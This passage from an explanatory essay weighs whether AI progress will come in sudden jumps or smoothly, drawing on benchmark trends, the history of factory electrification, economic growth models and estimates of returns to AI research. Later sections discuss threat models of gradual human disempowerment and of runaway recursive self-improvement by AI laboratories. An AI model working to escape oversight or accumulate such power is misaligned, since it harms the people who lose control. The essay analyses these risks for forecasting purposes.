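AI Impacts' cases mostly fit his argument. Rival shipping lines competed for decades to hold the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, and the record rose in small steps. The *Great Eastern* could leap ahead in size because hardly anyone else wanted a ship that big. AI Impacts also found that the first versions of major inventions tend to be poor. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, the first nonstop flight across it, by Alcock and Brown, ended in a crash landing in Ireland,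 and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, as Christiano accepts. AI Impacts attributes this to the war. The engineers needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials, so they solved the practical problems before their first test. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* adds that physicists did not discover that a bomb was possible until it was already worth building, so nobody had spent the previous decades making weaker ones.

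Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions usually come first, but doubts that they will do enough to matter. A pile of uranium with a *k* of 0.98 is only slightly worse than one with a *k* of 1.01, but nobody would use it for power or be alarmed by it. Likewise, an AI that can do nine-tenths of a researcher's work may still spend most of its time waiting for the researcher, so an AI that can also do the last tenth might speed up the work far more than the small improvement suggests. He also complains that people choose the smooth curve afterwards. A language model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as the model grows, but nobody could have used that curve to predict when models would start writing working programs.

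The example of the researcher shows that Christiano's premise 3 can fail when a slightly worse version is much less useful. A car that drives itself 99% of the time, for instance, still needs a driver, so it can't replace taxis. But developers earn billions selling AI that does part of a job, so for most kinds of work the worse versions do seem useful enough for somebody to build.

As a test case, Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated in 2021 and 2022 how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Christiano's estimate was about 8%, and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

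Yudkowsky was closer, but he had rated the outcome only twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result is only weak evidence for his view. A slightly worse version did come first, since a DeepMind system had missed gold by one point in 2024. Christiano seems to have been right that progress would come in steps but wrong about how soon it would reach gold.

His argument doesn't establish how long the worse version will exist before the better one arrives. An examination board could rewrite its rules with a year's notice, but it might not be able to arrange a meeting within six weeks.

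### The measured trend in AI

AI Impacts examined two trends in AI and found no jump in either. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the current AI boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Newer measures try to cover the much wider abilities of today's AI.

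Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the record score rises from 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's newest model a score of 167. Epoch finds that the record grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

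AI Impacts' formula gives a very small jump for Astra. Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5, which equals 1.2 years of progress at 14 points a year. The gain took nearly 1.1 years, so Astra arrived less than two months early. A ten-year jump would need a gain of 140 points at once, more than three times the total rise since GPT-4. The trend steepened in 2024 but had no large, sudden jump.

It is harder to tell whether the index is still accelerating. Epoch's fits to the wider record stay close to a steady 14 or 15 points a year. Between the four models named here, the yearly rise grew from about 9 points to 11 and then 16, but four models chosen because they are famous are a poor sample.

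METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) lists horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates show slower growth. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, puts the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires an 80% success rate.

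Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, less than three months after Opus 4.5. Compared with a trend that doubles every four months, this was two to four months ahead, depending on how much the correction lowered Opus 4.5's score.

Since then METR's measure has been close to its upper limit. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours and warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Those tasks would not have revealed a jump in a model's true horizon from 16 hours to 500, so the lack of a visible jump in METR's data after March 2026 is not evidence that none occurred.

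A deeper problem with testing AI this way is that almost no advance can count as a jump when progress is already very fast. AI Impacts counts only advances worth at least ten years of earlier progress. If the time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or about a billionfold increase. To count as a jump, the successor to a model with a 320-minute horizon would have to handle tasks that take a person more than 600,000 years.

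A commenter on Sempere's post used the same arithmetic to reassure readers. If a government had secretly spent a trillion dollars on AI when the largest projects cost about $100 million, it would have been ten thousand times ahead. But developers were then increasing their computing power so fast that this lead amounted to less than four years of progress.

That makes a jump in the technical sense unlikely, but a steep, steady trend can produce more change in two years than a large jump in a slow trend. The *Great Eastern* was centuries ahead of the trend in ship size but only six times the size of its rivals. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years.

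### How one test can leap while the index climbs

Scores on some individual tests have risen much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2% (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

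A smooth rise in ability can produce scores like these. Epoch's index uses a formula of this kind:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is a model's general ability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* is how sharply scores respond to ability. *a* is large when a test's questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can soon answer most of them, and small when the questions range from easy to very hard.

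The table shows what models of increasing ability would score on a test with a *D* of 160 if *a* were 0.8 and if it were 0.2.

| Ability (*C*) | Score if questions are equally hard (*a* = 0.8) | Score if questions vary widely (*a* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 153 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 157 | 8% | 35% |
| 160 | 50% | 50% |
| 163 | 92% | 65% |

At 15 points a year, an increase from 153 to 163 takes eight months. In that time, one test goes from apparently hopeless to nearly solved, while the other rises by less than half its range. An index that combines many tests of different difficulty climbs steadily because scores on some tests are only starting to rise as others approach 100%.

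ARC-AGI-3 fits this pattern fairly well. The odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) are a better measure than the percentage. If we treat the scores as success rates, the odds were about 1 to 199 in March, 1 to 2.3 in late July and 1.7 to 1 in early September. They grew about threefold a month over the first four months and 2.7-fold a month over the next six weeks. Astra was about three months ahead of the trend set by the first two scores when measured in percentage points, but slightly behind it when measured in odds.

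There are only three scores, and the first is so close to zero that a small error in it would change the odds a lot. ARC-AGI-3 also rewards efficient play, so its scores aren't exactly success rates. But the results give no good reason to think AI's general ability jumped between March and September.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. A company deciding whether Astra can do a job would care more about the higher figure, since the company can use whichever harness works best.

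Whether a particular balance holds may likewise depend less on AI's general ability, which Epoch's index tracks, than on its ability at one kind of task, as measured by a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3. A bank that checks customers' voices relies on one fairly narrow thing, that it is hard to imitate a voice well enough to fool its software. Fraudsters could go from almost always failing to usually succeeding within a few months, even while AI in general improved at its usual pace. An online university that sets hundreds of different kinds of assignment would more likely lose its defences against cheating a few at a time.

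## Why have economies absorbed large inventions slowly?

AI test scores rose steeply between 2023 and 2026, but no large economy's output grew at a similar pace. Earlier inventions took decades to show up in national economic figures, and some economists expect the same of AI.

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites the economist Charles Jones's point that electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate, even though some also made research more productive. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, without making its user 100 million times more productive.

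The roughly constant growth rate is probably the best evidence that societies have a balance that new technology doesn't easily upset. Income itself still rose about twentyfold in 150 years, and daily life changed almost completely.

The reason the rate stayed constant is less clear. Something in the economy may dampen every shock, or growth may need a steady supply of great inventions just to stay at 2%, and until now they have kept coming. If the second explanation is right, nothing would pull growth back to 2% after a much larger invention. A society can also change faster than the 2% rate suggests. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, largely by adopting techniques that richer countries already had.

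### Weak links

Jones argues that economies absorb large inventions slowly because production has weak links. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold, although most of the shuttle worked perfectly. The economist Michael Kremer later built a theory of economic development on the idea that one weak part can ruin the whole. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even unlimited free software would leave people short of houses, electricity and nurses. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, total output rises by only 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he assumes is half of all economic inputs.

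That figure depends heavily on how well plentiful inputs can stand in for scarce ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of all inputs free and unlimited while the rest stay fixed. If σ is below 1, a standard model of production has output rising to

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

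times its old level. With *s* at 0.5 and σ at 0.2, that is 2^0.25, or 1.19, which matches Jones's 19%. Other values give very different answers.

| Share of inputs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | up 0.5% | up 2% | up 8% |
| 50% | up 19% | doubles | 16 times |
| 90% | up 78% | 10 times | 10,000 times |

At a σ of 1 or more, output has no limit. Weak links therefore protect strongly against a sudden boom while AI does only some kinds of work, but much less if it comes to do nearly all of them, for example by running robots. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones considers it quite possible that automating intelligence will raise growth above 2%, and he expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

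### How factories went electric

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared this puzzle with American factories' switch from steam to electricity.

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). The table shows how quickly motors then spread. The figures up to 1904 come from *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), and the later ones from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

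| Year | Electric share of the power driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts passed to the next storey through holes that helped fires spread. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room.

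At first, owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver, but the weavers' work hardly changed. Later, many owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft.

The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Without shafts to hold up, factories could be light, single-storey buildings, and managers could place machines in the order the work reached them and alter one department without stopping the others. But an owner usually needed a new building to get all this. The old mill was already paid for and might have twenty good years left, so a new one had to save enough to cover its whole cost.

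Electrifying factories became more worthwhile around the time of the First World War, for several reasons. The real price of electricity had fallen by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but fell by about 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. State regulation let utilities build large regional networks that town governments had made difficult. Mass immigration from Europe stopped, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Higher wages made labour-saving factories more attractive, so electricity wasn't the only cause of what followed.

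Between 1919 and 1929, factory output grew more than 5% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it, compared with less than 1% a year over the previous thirty years or so. By Devine's figures, factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919 with 5% fewer hours of work. Yet the surge looks much smaller in national statistics. David and Wright report that manufacturing productivity rose by about 76% over the decade, but productivity in the private economy as a whole rose by 22%, partly because it rose by only 14% in farming.

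Factories thus took more than forty years to absorb electricity, but they never returned to steam. This was a delay, which differs from the negative feedback that the equilibrium argument relies on. A delay gives people time to write laws or learn new trades, but it doesn't reverse the change or protect people who fail to use that time.

David saw parallels between computers and electric motors but warned against using the history of motors to predict the future of computers. The electric share of factory power took 25 years to rise from about 0.5% to 38%. He estimated that computers took 18 years to make the same rise as a share of the services that businesses get from their equipment. He also showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it is more than halfway through its spread, so weak early growth is a poor guide to its eventual effect. But he thought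 the speed of any later spread would depend on choices that businesses and governments had not yet made.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied similar reasoning to AI in an April 2025 essay. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, and Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users try the product, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and habits adapt to it, and software might then be tailored closely to each person.

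Speeding up an early stage doesn't speed up the later ones. A developer might train a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it may need new procedures, insurance and perhaps a new law. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

In September 2025 they restated their case on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly, so they think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. Even AI that improved itself wouldn't change their own view much, because they think the main limits on its power lie outside the AI itself. They add that "normal" doesn't mean dull or harmless. They also say that if their thesis is wrong, it is probably wrong as a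 whole rather than in a few details.

This makes the theory almost impossible to test with benchmarks. The fair test is how fast people and organisations adopt AI, and whether adoption speeds up as AI improves.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and will then be able to do whatever Narayanan and Kapoor assume it can't. Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the first effects may be gradual but denies that this makes AI like past technologies. Both sides would expect a slow start.

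Whether a very capable AI could shorten the later stages depends on what causes the delay. If a company is slow because it has too few people who can redesign its work, AI could do the redesigning. If a medical regulator wants to see how patients fare over five years, AI can't shorten the wait. New companies could also avoid some delays. An insurer that started with AI staff would have no claims department to reorganise, just as a newly built factory of the 1920s had no shafts to scrap. It could then take customers from older firms that adapted slowly. Competition usually limits powerful newcomers, but in this case it would help AI spread.

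In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy but not about AI's dangers. He is worried enough about its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons to support extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some models.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reply that such restrictions have serious drawbacks and wouldn't last, because rivals can match the best models within months and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks. But they also accept that an attacker can skip slow organisational change, which is a large exception to the pattern of slow adoption. A bank may spend three years approving an AI system for its own staff, while a fraudster can use the same system on the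 day it comes out. The slow spread of AI through the economy is therefore evidence about jobs and output, but weak evidence about how quickly attackers can use it.

### Adoption, output and jobs in 2026

Thompson found little sign of an economic break in May 2026. American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

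Firms appear to have adopted AI faster than they adopted electric motors. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. That is about six percentage points a year, compared with roughly one a year for motors between 1899 and 1904. The two measures aren't equivalent, because a firm can count as an AI user even if it does very little with AI, while the figures for motors measure the share of power that was electric. A survey by the consultancy McKinsey, also from August 2026, suggests that much of the use of AI was still shallow. It found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of respondents reporting any effect on profits remained at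 37%.

In software, the industry where AI had gone furthest, weak links limited the gains. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. People still had to decide what to build, test it and find users, and AI had apparently helped less with those steps.

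The clearest effect on jobs was among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 no widespread job loss, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Companies may find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff. If so, total employment would respond late, and national figures would be a poor early warning.

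All this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but it also fits the AI Futures Project's account, in which the great change begins only once AI can largely improve itself. The two accounts' predictions should differ later. If AI becomes much more capable and firms still take years to reorganise around it, that will be much stronger evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

### When growth did speed up

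American growth since 1870 has all happened within the industrial age, so it can't show what happens when one age gives way to another. Over a much longer period, growth has sped up enormously.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three modes of growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady rate. Bostrom gives the doubling times in *Superintelligence*.

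| Mode | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

Each growth mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern repeated, a new mode would double output every week or two. Hanson says only that the data "weakly" suggest this could happen within a century, and he expects the whole economy to speed up rather than one project growing far faster than the rest.

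The estimates are fragile. The doubling time of 6.3 years comes from Hanson's fitted curve and describes a speed that industry was still approaching. It means growth of about 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. An earlier summary, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), put the current doubling time at 15 years and the next at anything from one month to four years. The estimates also extrapolate from only two past changes of mode.

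Other researchers see one continuous acceleration instead of steps. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism: more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. If the growth rate of population *P* is proportional to population itself, then

d*P*/d*t* = *aP*²

and the solution is *P* = 1/(*a*(*T* − *t*)), where *a* is a constant and *T* is a date at which population becomes infinite. This curve is a hyperbola. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes 1,000 years and the next 500, the whole endless series fits into 2,000 years. The 1960 forecast of infinite population by 2026 used nearly the same curve.

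Real growth stopped following that curve in the twentieth century, when richer parents began having fewer children and extra output no longer led to extra population growth. David Roodman, who fitted a hyperbolic model that allows for random shocks, notes in his account for Open Philanthropy that some earlier slowdowns ended in a burst of invention. He thinks the present slowdown may be different, but that it is impossible to be sure.

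Very little data exists to show whether growth accelerated in steps or along a hyperbola. Nobody recorded the world's output in 5000 BC, so Hanson relied on a series in which the economist Brad De Long had combined modern output figures with older estimates of population, many of which are little more than guesses. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed the evidence in 2020, argued that it is too poor to show steady acceleration before the industrial revolution. He thought there may be only one well-documented acceleration. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, treats it as undisputed that growth has been by far the fastest in the industrial phase, but leaves open whether this came from continuous acceleration or a new mode.

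AI matters to both theories because it could restore the lost feedback. An economy could turn output into more chips and robots faster than into more adults. If these machines did people's work, more capital would produce more output, which would pay for more capital. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that many growth models predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough.

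That loop isn't necessarily fast. Suppose a fully automated economy reinvests a quarter of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If the capital stock is worth three years of output, as in many rich countries, growth is 0.25/3 − 0.05, or about 3.3% a year. For growth to reach 30% a year, the capital would have to produce output equal to its own value in under nine months. Explosive growth would therefore require cheap, productive machines as well as automation, and the machines would have to arrive before land, energy or another weak link limits growth.

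The earlier accelerations also took a long time. Farming spread over thousands of years, and British income per person was still growing by less than 1% a year in the late eighteenth century. The long record shows that growth isn't fixed at 2% a year and can change greatly, but it contains no example of a very large change within a few years.

### Losing influence without a jump

Slow change can also end badly. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their economies, governments and culture even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI ever turns hostile.

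They argue that these systems serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by income tax has more reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated than one funded by oil. As AI takes over more of the work, companies and governments would depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. Losses in one area could then spread to another. If most income went to the owners of AI, for instance, they could pay for lobbying that kept their taxes low.

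If the share of a country's income that goes to human workers fell by 2% of its level each year, it would halve in about 35 years, though no single year's fall need look alarming. Each step could be sensible for whoever took it, and a company that refused might lose to one that didn't. The negative feedback that keeps institutions responsive to people would weaken until a shock that people could once have resisted could push them aside.

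*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), one of the few published replies, objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while human power declines. Wars, chip shortages or regulation could indeed halt progress for years, but human power might keep declining during a pause. Factories kept switching to motors for decades after engineers had worked out how to use them, and companies could likewise go on replacing people with existing AI systems. A pause would limit how much influence people lost, though, if it came before AI systems were good enough to do most jobs.

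Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages suggest a stronger reply. If AI has to pass through products, early users and reorganised institutions before it changes society, people get many chances to steer it. They could tax AI companies, reserve some decisions for humans, or give every citizen a share of the profits. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can avoid the outcome, but only with international coordination, regulation and much more research.

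People disagree about how long those chances last. Factory workers in the 1920s had leverage because even an electrified factory stopped when they went on strike. Workers replaced by AI would lack that leverage and have to rely on votes, property and the goodwill of officials. Workers could win taxes and ownership rules more easily while employers still needed them.

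## Would AI that improves AI run away?

An AI laboratory can avoid much of the delay that held back electric motors, because it both makes the new tool and is the first to use it. A model that is good at AI research can start work on its successor as soon as its own training ends, even if hospitals have not yet approved it. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In economists' models of his argument, the outcome depends on whether AI researchers become more productive faster than research gets harder.

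### How each doubling pays for the next

Imagine a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, where AI does all the research. Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of useful work the AI gets out of each chip. If a better algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, *S* has doubled. Let *R* be cumulative research input, the total effort that people and AIs have ever spent on improving the software. In the simplest model,

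*S* = *Rʳ*

with *S* and *R* both equal to 1 at the start. The exponent *r* is the returns to research, the number of times *S* doubles when *R* doubles once.

Because the number of chips is fixed, the AI researchers add to *R* in proportion to *S*:

d*R*/d*t* = *cS*

where *c* is a constant. To double *S*, they have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But they also work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

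If *r* is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but research also goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research as the last, so it takes 1.35 times as long. If *r* is 1.2, it needs about 1.8 times as much and takes 0.89 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months at *r* = 0.7 | Months at *r* = 1 | Months at *r* = 1.2 |
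|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 8.1 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Third | 10.9 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 19.7 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Total | 59 | 30 | 24 |

At *r* = 1.2, the next five doublings take less than 14 months and the five after that less than eight. An endless series of doublings would take about 55 months (6/(1 − 0.891)). Software can't improve without end, so something must stop the process before then, but the software might already have doubled many times.

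The threshold for *r* is 1, as it is for *k* in a chain reaction. When *r* is below 1, software efficiency keeps growing, but more slowly each time, whereas a chain reaction with *k* below 1 dies out.

### Acceleration, speed and size

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it is. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes five years, five doublings take twenty years. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, five doublings take ten months, even though each takes longer than the last. The first doubling might be very short if AI suddenly replaced a small human team and supplied many times as much labour. If AI took over one task at a time, much of that gain would already have arrived by the time it did them all.

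The size of the change depends on how many times efficiency can double and how much capability each doubling adds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when its training computation grows 2.7-fold, and assumes that an equal gain in efficiency from better algorithms raises the score by the same amount. Five doublings of efficiency would then add about 22 points, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate of 15 points a year.

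Recent progress has come from more chips as well as better software, so a laboratory with fixed chips and an *r* of 1.2 would at first improve its AI more slowly than AI is improving now. The start of an explosion would therefore look like a slowdown for about two years. Each doubling would add about 4.5 points, and the sixth would be the first to come quickly enough to beat the present pace.

### Estimating *r*

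When efficiency and research input both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the input. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. These rates give an *r* of 1.07.

Earlier estimates also used other kinds of software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed methods for measuring how research effort turns into progress, and found the task "riddled with difficulties". Their case studies included computer chess. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the growth of research input in several fields with how fast efficiency had doubled. Davidson and Houlden (2025) relied on computer vision,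 and Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied vision and language models. Tadepalli puts the results side by side. The last column shows how long five doublings would take at each end of the range, again if the first takes six months.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 12 years to 26 months |
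| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 | 30 to 14 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 49 years to 14 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 27 to 14 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 53 to 17 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 26 years to 15 months |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which slightly favours acceleration. But four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1, so the data don't settle whether progress would accelerate at all.

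The biggest uncertainty is how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that include efficiency growth of 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, those rates would give an *r* of about 0.5 and 2.7, respectively. Both estimates could be right, since they measure different things, but researchers would still have to decide which one matters for self-improvement.

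Tadepalli argues that the relevant efficiency is that of running a trained model, because it determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can have. His best direct evidence is the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, which suggests that this efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year. Because the data cover only a few openly released models over a short period, he combines this estimate with three others based on training.

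The right measure of research input is also unclear. Headcount leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues count both people and chips, and estimate that each has roughly tripled every year. They combine this with a tripling of efficiency to get an *r* of exactly 1, which is the dividing line. Because the inputs are round numbers, the result is weak evidence about which side of the line *r* is on.

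These estimates all come from a period when humans did the research and their numbers grew a few-fold a year. If a laboratory suddenly ran a million copies of one model, many of them might work on the same idea. In that case, *r* would be lower than these estimates.

### Experiments and training runs

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. The simplest model leaves this out and treats research as pure thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%. If a thousand times as many AI researchers shared the same chips, they might just wait much longer to run their experiments.

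How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so extra research effort could make up for fewer experiments. Their other model accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems. In that model, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, so extra researchers add almost nothing without extra chips.

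People who expect an explosion can reply that better software also lets each experiment use less computing power. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size. This argument holds if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test each idea at the scale of their newest system, larger experiments use up the savings. Whitfill and Wu's data on computing and wages were limited, and they call for randomised trials to settle the question.

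Past progress in algorithms may also have depended on having more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many improvements to AI algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which ability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 2 to 10 raises ability from 20 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until more chips arrive. They also give a more hopeful explanation of the same finding. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their employers kept buying chips, in which case AI researchers with fixed hardware could look for a different kind.

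Training also takes time, but the delay might matter less than it seems. Suppose each new model needs a three-month training run and brings at most one doubling of efficiency. At an *r* of 1.2, the seventh doubling in the table is the first to take as little as three months, and by then software is already 64 times as efficient. From then on, efficiency could double only four times a year. That would end the runaway phase, but software would still become 16 times as efficient each year.

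Hardware need not stay fixed. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI could improve software, design better chips, or help to build more chips. The last two are slower because they involve factories. But the world's stock of AI chips is already growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures in Cunningham and colleagues, and sales of better AI help to pay for more chips.

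Growing hardware changes what an *r* below 1 means. If the chips that run AI researchers grow at a steady rate *h*, research input grows at the rate of software efficiency plus *h*, and software efficiency grows at *r* times that. The growth rate of efficiency, *g*, then settles where

*g* = *r*(*g* + *h*), or *g* = *rh*/(1 − *r*)

With an *r* of 0.7 and chips growing 3.3-fold a year, software efficiency would eventually double every three months. It now triples each year, which means it doubles every seven or eight months. The three-month figure is optimistic because it assumes that AI does all the research and that experiments never delay it. Still, the calculation shows that an *r* below 1 rules out a runaway from software alone but allows a large and lasting speed-up.

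The supply of chips could also slow. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. AI companies could run short of electricity or investors' money too.

### Work that stays human

Nor does AI yet do all the research. If some necessary tasks still need people, they become the weak links of the laboratory, as houses and nurses do in Jones's account of the whole economy. Tadepalli's model gives a formula for the limit. If AI can do a share *α* of research tasks, and does them instantly and free of charge, research can go at most

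(1/(1 − *α*))^(1/(1 − σ))

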